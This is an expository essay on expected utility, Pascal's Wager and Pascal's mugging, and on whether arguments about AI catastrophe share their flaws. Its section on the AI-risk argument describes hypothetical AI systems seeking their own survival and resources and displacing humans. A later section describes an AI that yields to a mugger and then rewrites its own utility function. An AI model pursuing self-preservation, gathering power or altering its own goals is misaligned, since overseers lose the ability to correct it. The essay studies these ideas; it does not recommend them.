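# Pascal's Wager, Pascal's mugging and the dispute over whether AI-risk arguments resemble them

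## Expected utility and the argument about AI risk

Pascal's Wager is an argument for believing in God, from the notes of the French mathematician Blaise Pascal published as *Pensées* (1670). He reasoned that heaven is infinitely valuable, so any chance of reaching it outweighs any finite sacrifice that belief might require. Pascal's mugging is a much more recent thought experiment in which a stranger promises an absurdly large but finite reward in exchange for a wallet. A victim who decides by multiplying probabilities by payoffs may hand it over, even though he is nearly sure the stranger is lying. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name, as *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) notes.

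Some critics think that people who want more done to prevent an AI catastrophe reason in the same way. The writer Cory Doctorow drew the comparison in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), after sharing a stage in Montreal with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Doctorow says Bengio insisted that the possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible harm made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Others reject the comparison outright, including the blogger Ozy Brennan in Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Pascal's argument, the mugger's argument and much of the writing on AI risk rely on the same rule for choosing under uncertainty, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing that rule.

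### Choosing by expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. Carrying it is a nuisance on a dry day, but getting soaked is worse. The walker thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 and gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad that outcome is for the person choosing.

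| | It rains (0.6) | It does not rain (0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

This is a decision table. The rows are acts, the columns are states of the world that the walker cannot control, and the cells hold the utilities. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

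- taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- leaving it: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so the walker should take the umbrella. If rain were less likely than not, the walker should leave the umbrella behind.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose the walker minds the rain less and finds the umbrella more of a bother, so that the outcomes score 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free. The ranking has not changed, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. The usual way to measure utilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains with holidays, is to ask people to compare outcomes with lotteries. Suppose a person likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility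 of 0. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is worth 0.75 to her.

Decision theorists often treat a probability as a degree of belief, meaning how confident someone is that something will happen. This lets the expected utility rule cover events with no track record. A mountaineer may have good weather statistics for her region, but she still has to judge whether they apply to the day of her climb. For AI catastrophe there are no statistics. People in the field call their personal probability of such a catastrophe "P(doom)", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating it.

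One old defence of maximising expected utility is that people who do so fare better over a long run of bets, but that gives little reassurance to someone facing a bet that comes only once. The more influential defence starts from preferences. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. One of those conditions, continuity, is important for Pascal's Wager. Very roughly, it requires that no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. People do cross a street to pick up a $10 note they have dropped, despite a minute chance of being killed by a car, even though accepting any risk of death for $10 can sound wrong.

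### Bounded, unbounded and infinite utility

Nothing so far fixes how large a utility can be. There are three possibilities.

Utility is *bounded* if there is a number that no outcome's value exceeds. It is *unbounded* if every outcome has a finite value but there is no upper limit on those values. It is *infinite* if some single outcome is worth more than any finite amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the entry on rivals to expected utility, treats infinite outcomes and unbounded finite ones as two separate problems for the rule of maximizing expected utility, and uses Pascal's Wager as its example of an infinite outcome.

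Whether a tiny chance at a huge prize is worth taking can depend on whether utility has an upper limit. For example, someone must give up 1 unit of utility for a one-in-a-million chance at a prize. If utility has a ceiling of 1,000 units, the chance is worth at most 0.001 units, so no prize can make the trade a good one. If utility is unbounded, a prize of 2 million units makes the chance worth 2 units, and the trade is good. If the chance fell to one in a trillion, a prize of 2 trillion units would make it worth the same. With an infinite prize, the trade is good at any positive probability, because any positive number times infinity is infinite.

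Mathematicians ran into this problem long before anyone applied it to muggers. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game of chance in a letter, and his cousin Daniel published a paper about it in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, from which the game takes its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the standard form. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first flip the player wins $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on, the prize doubling each time. The expected winnings are

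1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

and the sum grows without end. A player who maximised expected money would therefore pay any finite price for one game, even though three times in four he would win no more than $4. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25.

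In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér argued that money differs from the use people can make of it, and that to a sensible man twenty million coins are worth no more than ten million. A ceiling of this kind makes the game's expected value finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a ceiling of about $17 million and gets a top price a little above $25, very near Hacking's figure. The prizes for heads on the first 24 flips each add $1 to the expected value, for a total of $24. The chance that all 24 flips land tails is about 1 in 16.8 million, and in that case the prize counts as $17 million, which adds roughly one more dollar.

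Cramer recognized that many people would reject the idea that money adds no value beyond some point. He also proposed a scale on which each extra coin adds less value than the one before, with value rising as the square root of the sum. Daniel Bernoulli used a logarithm instead. Both scales give the St. Petersburg game a finite value, even though neither has an upper limit.

This worked for two centuries, until Karl Menger showed in 1934 that the paradox returns if the prizes grow fast enough to offset their diminishing value. In the modern version, the player wins 2, 4, 8 and so on units of utility, in whatever goods are needed to provide them. Diminishing returns don't resolve this version, because prizes measured in utility already account for them. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational person's utility must be bounded.

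Every prize in this game is finite, but the expected utility is infinite because the game offers ever better prizes with ever smaller probabilities. The problem remains even if one objects that the bank could never pay or, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey did, that anyone who offers the game is a liar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that if a player gives the offer any probability above zero of being genuine, the expected utility of accepting it is infinite.

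An infinite outcome breaks the continuity condition. Suppose heaven has infinite utility, and compare a pleasant ordinary life with a lottery between heaven and a dull life. The lottery is better than the pleasant life if it gives any chance of heaven, however small, and worse if it gives none. No probability of heaven makes the two equally good, so the method used to assign Bangkok a utility doesn't work here.

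### The argument about AI risk in outline

People state the case for worrying about AI in many ways. Most versions come down to something like this:

1. People may build AI systems more capable than themselves.
2. The goals of those systems, or the uses that people make of them, may be hard to control.
3. The result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been.
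4. So effort to lower the risk is worth its cost.

Writers often combine the first two steps. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper that argues for an international duty to regulate AI, reduces the whole problem to the prospect of humanity creating something more powerful than itself and losing control of it.

The second step covers two dangers, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses in turn. The first is accident and misuse, such as somebody using an AI system to design a pathogen that is deadlier and spreads more easily than anything in nature. The second, which gets more attention in the literature, is a system that pursues its own goals against human interests. The argument for this second danger relies on instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any purpose, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. *Why They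 Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains of steps, and finds 14 chains from 12 speakers that make a similar argument. In these chains, a very capable system seeks its own survival and more resources, and most of the goals it could have leave no place for humans, so it displaces them. Another 6 chains, from 4 speakers, rely only on the gap in intelligence. They argue that a much cleverer being can predict and exploit a less clever one, which can then neither control it nor bargain with it.

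None of this establishes that control will fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It reports that "some experts" believe sufficiently capable systems may be difficult to control. It treats as separate questions whether future systems will be able to undermine human control and whether any would do so.

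As for the third step, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) counts three things as existential: a threat to humanity's existence, its lasting disempowerment, and a collapse of civilisation too severe to recover from. A catastrophe can therefore be existential even if people survive it, provided the damage can never be repaired.

### How likely, and what to do

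The first three steps are claims about what people may build, how it may behave and what might follow. Someone could accept all three and still do nothing. The fourth step is a claim about how to act, and the dispute over Pascal is about that step. The word "risk" makes it easy to confuse the two kinds of claim. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes several senses of the word. In one, a risk is a probability, such as a 5% risk that a chatbot gives a wrong answer. In another, it is probability times consequence, so an unlikely event can still be a large risk. For example, a 1% chance of bad medical advice, at an average liability cost of $500,000, makes an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation.

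A decision table helps to distinguish the claims. The baseline risk, *p*, is the probability that the catastrophe happens if one does nothing more to prevent it. An effort to prevent it costs *c* and lowers that probability by *d*. The catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*.

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the effort | probability *p* − *d*; utility −*L* − *c* | probability 1 − *p* + *d*; utility −*c* |
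| Do nothing more | probability *p*; utility −*L* | probability 1 − *p*; utility 0 |

This effort is meant to change the odds, whereas carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, so each row has its own probabilities. The expected utility of making the effort is −(*p* − *d*)*L* − *c*, and that of doing nothing more is −*pL*. The first exceeds the second by *dL* − *c*, so the effort is worth its cost when the reduction in risk times the loss is greater than the cost. The baseline risk *p* matters only because *d* cannot exceed it.

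Suppose the catastrophe would destroy a million units of utility and the effort to prevent it would use up one. Someone who puts the baseline risk at 20% but thinks the effort would lower that probability by only one in a trillion should not make the effort, because the expected gain is a millionth of a unit. Someone who puts the baseline risk at 0.1% but thinks the effort would halve it should go ahead, because the expected gain is 500 units. The philosopher Elliott Thornley draws this distinction between the size of the risk and how much the effort would reduce it in the title of an essay, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026).

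The table is crude in that *c* has to represent everything the effort gives up, including any benefits of AI that it delays or forgoes. Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* asks how probable the destruction of humanity would have to be to outweigh those benefits, and takes one answer from Pascal.

Economists have worked out versions of the fourth step. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who looks after everyone's welfare and can pay to eliminate an extinction risk from AI. For one set of small risks, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year. The planner would give up a substantial share even where the long-run risk seems almost negligible, particularly if AI makes the economy grow fast and the planner cares nearly as much about later years as about the present. The model assumes that payment removes the risk entirely, so the difference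 it makes equals the size of the risk. How much risk a real effort would remove is part of the dispute.

Critics argue that the fourth step, like the Wager and the mugging, relies on multiplying an enormous stake by a probability that is tiny or has no real basis. They conclude that anyone who would refuse the mugger should also reject this argument.

Whether AI-risk arguments share the flaws of Pascal's Wager and Pascal's mugging depends first on what goes wrong in each, and whether it is the same thing in both. It also depends on how probable an AI catastrophe is, whether anyone has good grounds for the estimate, and how much a given person, laboratory or government can change that probability. The remaining questions are how much would be lost in a catastrophe and whether acting on the worry could also cause losses on that scale.

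## Pascal's Wager and its decision table

The fragment that contains the Wager is headed "Infinite, nothing". Ian Hacking describes the manuscript as two pieces of paper covered on both sides with handwriting going in all directions, full of erasures and afterthoughts. Pascal never turned his notes into a finished book, and scholars still disagree about how to divide this fragment into separate arguments.

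Pascal thought reason could not settle whether God exists, and he asked what a person who cannot settle it should do. Jackson and Rogers (2019) point out in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* that the Muslim theologian Al-Ghazālī had a version of this argument before him. Pascal added a calculation in which he weighed chances against prizes as a gambler would, and Hacking calls the result the first well-understood contribution to decision theory.

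### Four arguments in one fragment

*Pascal's Wager*, Alan Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds four arguments in Pascal's fragment, only one of which usually goes by that name. All four recommend "wagering for God". Pascal knew that people cannot simply decide to believe. When his imaginary opponent complains that he is made in such a way that he cannot believe, Pascal tells him to start by acting like a believer, taking holy water and having masses said. Wagering for God therefore means permanently adopting a way of life that fosters belief. Anyone who doesn't is wagering against God, intentionally or not.

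The simplest of the arguments uses no probabilities. If God exists, those who wager for him gain everything and those who wager against him end in misery. If God does not exist, both keep what they had. Wagering for God therefore *superdominates* wagering against, meaning that its worst outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of the alternative, and in at least one state of the world it does strictly better. In Pascal's words, "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." Pascal's imagined opponent immediately objects that he may be staking too much. A religious life takes time and rules out some pleasures, and nothing makes up for these losses if God does not exist, so wagering for God would no longer superdominate.

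Pascal answers by granting that there is a stake and treating God's existence as a coin toss. A player who risks one life at even odds to win two breaks even, since 1/2 × 2 = 1. If he could win three, the gamble would be worth 1.5 lives, and he would be foolish to refuse it. The prize is an eternity of happy life, so he should certainly play. Hacking calls the even odds "a monstrous premiss". Not knowing whether something is true does not make it as likely as not, just as a lottery ticket does not have a one-half chance of winning merely because it will either win or lose.

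Pascal argues that when the prize is infinite, the gamble is worth taking at any chance of winning, so long as only "a finite number of chances of loss" stand against it. Philosophers call this argument Pascal's Wager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* points out that Pascal slips back to assuming equal chances shortly afterwards.

At the end of the fragment, Pascal claims that the wagerer also gains in this life, becoming faithful, humble, grateful and a sincere friend, and giving up only "poisonous pleasures". If that is right, even the worst result of wagering for God is better than the best result of wagering against him, so wagering for God carries no risk. Hájek considers this argument valid even for someone who thinks God might be impossible. But it assumes that a religious life is better than any other for whoever takes it up, whether or not God exists,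 and many unbelievers would deny that.

### The table and the calculation

The modern statement of the Wager uses this decision table, in which *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ can be any finite numbers:

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

It has three premises:

1. The utilities in the table are correct.
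2. Rationality requires you to give God's existence a probability above zero.
3. Rationality requires you to choose the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

The expected utilities are:

- wagering for God: *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁ = ∞
- wagering against God: *p* × *f*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₃, which is finite

So rationality requires you to wager for God. Some commentators read the unbeliever's misery as hell and replace *f*₂ with −∞. But Pascal writes that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect, which counts against this reading.

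Replacing ∞ with a finite prize *V* shows why the size of *p* doesn't matter if it is positive. If a life without religion is worth 10 units whether or not God exists, and a religious life is worth nothing if he doesn't, then wagering for God has an expected utility of *pV* and is the better choice when *V* is greater than 10/*p*. If *p* is one in a million, the prize must exceed 10 million units. The required prize is finite for any positive *p*, so an infinite prize always exceeds it. The argument fails at *p* = 0 because ∞ × 0 = 0 by the usual convention. Wagering for God is then worth only *f*₁, and the premises don't guarantee that *f*₁ is greater than *f*₃.

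### Many gods

The table has only two columns, and by "God" Pascal presumably meant the God of the Catholic Church. In 1746 Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as well this way. In 1966 the philosopher James Cargile showed how easily one can invent more gods. For every real number, one can imagine a god who would rather contemplate that number than do anything else.

Jackson and Rogers examine what happens when the table includes a second religion and, if either religion is true, the other's followers go to an infinitely bad hell.

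| | Christianity is true | Islam is true | Atheism is true | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believe Christianity | ∞ | −∞ | *f* | ∞ − ∞ |
| Believe Islam | −∞ | ∞ | *f* | ∞ − ∞ |
| Believe atheism | −∞ | −∞ | *f* | −∞ |

The expression ∞ − ∞ has no value, so the calculation cannot rank the two religions. Atheism still comes out badly unless the table includes a possibility that Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober proposed, in which undiscovered laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure after death and believers eternal pain. This is far-fetched but not contradictory, and anyone who gives it a positive probability gets ∞ − ∞ in all three rows.

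The many-gods objection requires rival gods who offer infinite rewards and make incompatible demands. A god who offers only a finite reward doesn't affect the decision, because the infinite rewards outweigh it. And if several gods would save anyone who held some belief common to all their religions, a person could simply adopt that belief. Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people who wager for him and rewards people who don't, is one example of a rival that meets the requirement.

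George Schlesinger replied with a tie-breaking rule that when the expected utilities are infinite, one should choose the option most likely to bring the infinite reward. Few people find Cargile's gods as believable as the God of an established religion. Jeff Jordan would dismiss the outlandish ones because no tradition supports them. Schlesinger and William Lycan argue that an absolutely perfect being is also the simplest hypothesis, because perfection implies all the other qualities that believers traditionally ascribe to God, while rival conceptions need further details.

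Other defenders appeal to Pascal's intended readers. James Franklin says that the worldly Parisians of 1660 took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (Herzberg 2011) likewise describes Pascal as addressing someone choosing between Christianity and atheism. Paul Saka answers that those Parisians knew of Judaism, Islam, paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have thought up more. Even if Franklin is right about 1660, his defence doesn't help a reader today who takes three religions seriously.

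Schlesinger's rule ranks the gods, but it removes much of what made the Wager attractive. Pascal was writing for someone whose reason "can decide nothing". The rule requires that person to judge which god is most probable, which is a question about evidence of the kind Pascal had set aside. The rule also covers only options with infinite expected utility. Where rival hells are infinitely bad, the expected utilities are undefined, and the rule as Schlesinger states it does not apply.

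### Doubts about the probability and the prize

A strict atheist assigns God's existence a probability of zero, perhaps because he thinks an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being is a contradiction. The Wager therefore gives him no reason to believe. The usual reply is that assigning zero is dogmatic if God's existence is possible at all, because the atheist will keep to zero whatever the evidence. Many philosophers hold that a rational person assigns zero only to impossibilities. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, point to a difficulty for this principle. A radium atom could decay at exactly noon, but standard probability theory assigns a probability of zero to its decaying at that or any other exact instant. So assigning something a probability of zero doesn't always mean ruling it out.

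Another way to resist the Wager is to assign no probability to God's existence, which leaves nothing to multiply by infinity. We know enough about a fair coin to give heads a probability of one half. But Pascal describes God's existence as a coin landing at the far end of an infinite distance, about which we know nothing, and it is not clear that anybody should put a number on that. Someone might instead have a range of probabilities. Hájek argues that the Wager fails if the range may include zero, and Susanna Rinard replies that rationality forbids such a range for anything that could be either true or false. It seems to me that the more Pascal insists that reason cannot tell us whether God exists, the weaker his claim that everyone must assign a positive probability. He could rely on his arguments that use no probabilities, but those depend on religion making this life better, or at least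 no worse.

The infinite prize violates the continuity condition, on which the standard case for maximising expected utility rests, so the Wager's first premise undermines its third. Hájek has replied that rational preferences need not be continuous. The older defence of expected utility, that maximising it gives the best results over many bets, does not support the Wager either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the strong law of large numbers, which ties average winnings to expected winnings, assumes a finite expectation.

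One can also doubt that a finite human being could enjoy an infinite reward. A defender can answer by making the reward finite. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, observes that only finitely many people will ever live, so there is a smallest probability among those who give God's existence a positive (and not infinitesimal) probability. Suppose it is one in a trillion. With the utilities used above, any prize over 10 trillion units would make wagering for God the better choice for the person with that probability and for everyone less sceptical. This finite version satisfies continuity and still works for every actual person Pascal could have hoped to persuade.

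### Whether the conclusion follows

Many of Pascal's critics, including Hacking, rejected his premises but agreed that the conclusion follows from them. Antony Duff argued in 1986 that it does not, and Hájek developed the argument in 2003. Their objection relies on mixed strategies, in which a person uses a chance device to choose which act to take.

Toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, wager for God; if tails, wager against him. The expected utility of this plan is

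1/2 × ∞ + 1/2 × [*p* × *f*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₃] = ∞

which is exactly what wagering for God outright is worth. The coin can be as unfavourable as you like. Someone who will wager for God only if a die lands six gets 1/6 × ∞, and someone who will do so only if ticket number one wins a million-ticket lottery gets 1/1,000,000 × ∞. Both products are infinite. Pascal's premises tell us to choose the act with the highest expected utility when there is one, and here a great many acts tie for the top.

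Ignoring the Wager ties with them too. Suppose you go out for a hamburger instead. There is some probability *q*, perhaps a very small one, that you will end up wagering for God anyway, through a chance conversation or a change of heart years later. The expected utility of the hamburger is then

*q* × ∞ + (1 − *q*) × (a finite amount) = ∞

Even a devil worshipper might come to believe in God at some point in his life, so devil worship also has infinite expected utility. In a later paper, Hájek adds that someone who is still undecided has no reason to stop deliberating, because he might eventually decide to wager for God, and that chance already gives deliberating infinite expected utility.

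Hájek argues that the Wager both succeeds and fails because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. The Wager therefore works however unlikely God is, but eating a hamburger ends up with the same infinite expected utility as resolutely believing in God. If every act is equally good, deliberation is pointless. Hájek takes this absurd result to show that infinite utilities of this kind have no place in decision theory.

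### Monton's reply

Bradley Monton (2011) argues in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* that tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God doesn't let anyone avoid the Wager. If the coin lands tails, you are an unbeliever facing the same choice as before, and if it was rational to toss the coin the first time, it is rational to toss it again. If you keep tossing, the coin will, with probability 1, eventually land heads. Since you can foresee this, you may as well wager for God now.

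Hájek said in an endnote that your expected utility stays infinite after a losing toss, whatever you do next. Monton compares the toss to a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $500, which is worth $50 before the draw and nothing once it has lost.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether people can come to believe by accident. Monton is right that the lost coin toss is now worthless, but if you might come to believe without trying, your next act has infinite expected utility even if you never touch the coin again. Monton concedes this, saying that his reply gives people who might end up believing anyway no reason to try to believe, and that it works only for people who can believe or disbelieve at will. This is a serious concession because the opponent in Pascal's text says he cannot do this.

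Monton himself describes the first of two further gaps, a delaying strategy in which someone resolves today to remain an atheist for 50 years and then believe. The plan has infinite expected utility because the chance of living that long is above zero, and no losing toss in the meantime can change that. The second gap is Robertson's strategy of rolling a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one and so on, and wagering for God if a particular side comes up. The chances shrink so quickly that the probability of ever wagering for God is only 1/2. Monton and Kenny Easwaran answer that an idealised person could finish Robertson's whole sequence in a moment and still have time for more rolls, and would be certain to wager for God if he could roll at uncountably many instants. They admit that nobody could do this, but think we should do what such a person would end up doing.

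### Comparing infinite prizes

Jackson and Rogers accept that the coin exposes a fault in the arithmetic but think the fault is only technical, because people can clearly prefer one infinite good to another. Anyone should choose an eternity of ecstasy over an eternity of moderate happiness, and a 0.999999 chance of heaven over a 0.000001 chance of the same heaven, but standard arithmetic gives both options in each pair the same value.

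Their repair assumes that a person can live forever but can feel only a finite amount of pleasure at any one moment. Each worldview then offers so much utility per year for so many years. They work out the expected utility of each choice over longer and longer periods and see what ratio the results settle into. Their example is a man called Peter who is choosing among eight worldviews. He gives atheism a probability of 0.5, and splits another 0.2 equally between two worldviews whose afterlives are long but not endless. The other five last forever:

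| Worldview | Peter's probability | Yearly utility if he chose it | Yearly utility if he did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism (everyone is saved) | 0.20 | 10 | 10 |
| Mormonism | 0.03 | 10 | −10 |
| Hinduism | 0.03 | 10 | −10 |
| Islam | 0.03 | 10 | −20 |
| Christianity | 0.01 | 10 | −20 |

Atheism is easily the best choice over a single lifetime, but over an endless future, any payoff that stops after a fixed number of years becomes negligible next to those that continue. Choosing Islam gives Peter an expected 2 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.5 units a year, compared with 1.2 for Mormonism or Hinduism, 0.9 for Christianity and 0.6 for staying an atheist. Islam comes out ahead because Peter thinks it as likely as any other religion that punishes outsiders forever, and its hell in this example is harsher than the Mormon or Hindu one. If he tossed a coin between Islam and atheism,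 he would expect 1.05 units a year, so tossing the coin is no longer as good as choosing Islam outright.

The figures are invented, and Peter would choose differently with other probabilities. Jackson and Rogers accept that Christianity no longer wins automatically, but they want to save the idea that infinite consequences deserve special attention. They also leave most conceivable gods out of the table because every decision table leaves possibilities out. That reason is less convincing here than in a decision about whether to carry an umbrella, since an omitted god could change the ranking. The limit on pleasure at any moment matters for the same reason. Jackson and Rogers note that without it, a worldview that promised enough pleasure could rank first even for people who thought it extremely unlikely.

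### Hájek's dilemma

In 2003, Hájek offered four of his own repairs to the Wager. In each, salvation is good enough to outweigh any earthly loss, but a 50% chance of salvation is worth less than certainty of it.

- *A different kind of infinite number.* The mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers include an infinite number, ω, that obeys ordinary arithmetic, so that ω/2 is smaller than ω.
- *Two kinds of value.* Any increase in the chance of heavenly value outranks any amount of earthly value, much as the first letter of a word outranks the second in a dictionary.
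- *Long-run averages.* Salvation brings one unit of utility per unit of time forever, so its average is 1. An earthly life followed by nothing has an average of 0, however pleasant it was.
- *A very large finite prize*, as in the version described earlier.

All four versions make the Wager valid, but Hájek thinks none is faithful to Pascal, who wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing to it and that whoever wins the wager gains everything. Salvation is supposed to be the best thing possible, yet each version allows something better. ω + 1 is greater than ω, an average of 2 is greater than an average of 1, and any finite prize could have been bigger. In the version with two kinds of value, God could have created a third kind that outranked both.

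Any defender of the Wager therefore faces a dilemma. If salvation is worth so much that adding to it makes no difference, as with ∞ + 1 = ∞, then halving the chance of it seems to make no difference either, and every act has the same expected value. If halving the chance makes a difference, then adding to the prize does too, and salvation is not the best possible thing. Pascal needs a quantity that addition cannot increase but that multiplying by a probability can reduce, and Hájek sees no prospect of finding one. Saying that humans can enjoy only so much doesn't help, because God could have made them able to enjoy more.

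In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) claims that the mixed-strategy objection and Hájek's worries both disappear if we compare outcomes by ratios of utility. Jackson and Rogers would rather give up Pascal's theology, because they find the claim that nothing could be better than heaven far less obvious than the claim that a 0.9 chance of heaven is better than a 0.1 chance. Michael Rota suggests that salvation might be the best thing possible for human beings as they are, even if we can conceive of something greater. Hájek later proposed a version of the Wager that appears valid and keeps salvation at ∞, but it sets damnation at −∞, which is hard to reconcile with what Pascal wrote about the outcast.

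A reader who isn't committed to Pascal's theology can answer Hájek's dilemma by accepting one of the repairs, which makes the argument valid. The objections to the premises remain, and the one about rival gods becomes harder to set aside, because the probability of each god now matters.

### Pascal's Revenge

Hájek argues that the Wager creates a problem even for people who reject Pascal's premises, which he calls "Pascal's Revenge". Suppose you think the Wager is almost certainly wrong, but give a probability of one in a billion to your situation being exactly as Pascal describes it. If it is, every act open to you has infinite expected utility. One billionth of infinity is still infinity, so every act has infinite expected utility for you as well, and you are no better able than Pascal to choose between them. If you also give some small probability to an infinitely bad outcome, the sums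 become ∞ − ∞ and you cannot evaluate your acts at all.

Being very confident that Pascal was wrong is therefore not enough. You would have to give his description a probability of exactly zero, which looks as dogmatic here as it did for God, or change how you handle infinite utilities. A method like Jackson and Rogers's would let you rank your acts again, but mainly by their infinite consequences, including those you think have only a one-in-a-billion chance of being real.

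## Pascal's mugging and why finite payoffs are enough

If infinite utilities have no place in decision theory, as Hájek concluded, then the Wager fails. Pascal's mugging uses only finite utilities to raise a similar problem for anyone who maximises expected utility, puts no upper limit on utility and gives even very strange possibilities a nonzero probability.

### A threat made to an AI

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars. If he doesn't get it, he threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people, a number so large that it needs its own notation. The Matrix is a computer simulation whose inhabitants take it for the real world. The stranger claims to come from outside it, where computers can run any finite number of simulated people.

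Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars because of a calculation. But he could not say which step of the calculation was wrong, and this bothered him because he was thinking about how to design an AI. A person can ignore an absurd answer, but an AI runs the code it has, whether or not that code is reasonable. If its designers had programmed it to work out probabilities and maximise expected utility, a philosopher could make the threat as a joke, and the AI might give more weight to five dollars than to the Earth. Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the problem with Peter de Blanc and two others in 2006. He had no solution that satisfied him, so he published the problem for philosophers to try.

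Pascal's mugging can also work on an agent that doesn't care about people. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Someone who claims to control the universe threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a few resources. A one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is credible could be enough to make the AI give in. It might then want to rewrite its utility function so that such threats stop working.

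### How large 3^^^^3 is

The notation comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Multiplication is repeated addition, and raising to a power is repeated multiplication. Knuth's arrows continue the series, with each extra arrow repeating the operation before it:

- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of powers, 3^(3^(3^…)), containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes
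- 3^^^^3 = 3^^^(3^^^3)

A tower of three threes is a 13-digit number. A tower of four has about 3.6 trillion digits, and 3^^^3 is a tower of more than seven trillion threes. It has more digits than the observable universe has atoms, so nobody could write it out in full.

The number 3^^^^3 belongs to a sequence that starts with 3, in which each later term is a tower of threes whose height is the previous term. The second term is a tower of three threes, which equals 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, which is written 3^^^3. The term in position 3^^^3 of this sequence is 3^^^^3.

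### Why the probability does not shrink fast enough

The obvious reply is that the stranger's story is absurd, so its probability must be small enough to cancel the stakes. Testing this requires a rule for how improbable an absurd story is. Yudkowsky used a complexity prior, which gives a hypothesis a lower starting probability the longer its shortest description is. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The description is a computer program that generates what would be true under the hypothesis, and its length is measured in bits (ones and zeroes). Each extra bit halves the probability, so a hypothesis that needs *n* bits starts at about 1 in 2ⁿ. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from evidence, starts with probabilities of this kind for every possible program.

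A 20-bit hypothesis therefore starts with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, points out that ordinary evidence can overcome odds like these. Anyone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the results ends up believing that a particular sequence occurred, even though it had that same probability beforehand.

The rule heavily penalizes the stranger's story, which is much longer as a program than it sounds in English. The program has to contain the physics of the outer world, the stranger's connection to it, and whatever state of mind leads a being with such powers to ask for five dollars. Similarly, "Thor did it" is a shorter explanation of lightning in English than the equations of electromagnetism, but a program that simulated Thor's mind would be far longer than one that simulated the equations.

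Suppose, for illustration, that all of this takes 10,000 bits. The story's probability is then about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰. If the stranger threatens a googol (10¹⁰⁰) people, the expected number of deaths is about 10⁻²⁹¹⁰, and the victim can ignore him.

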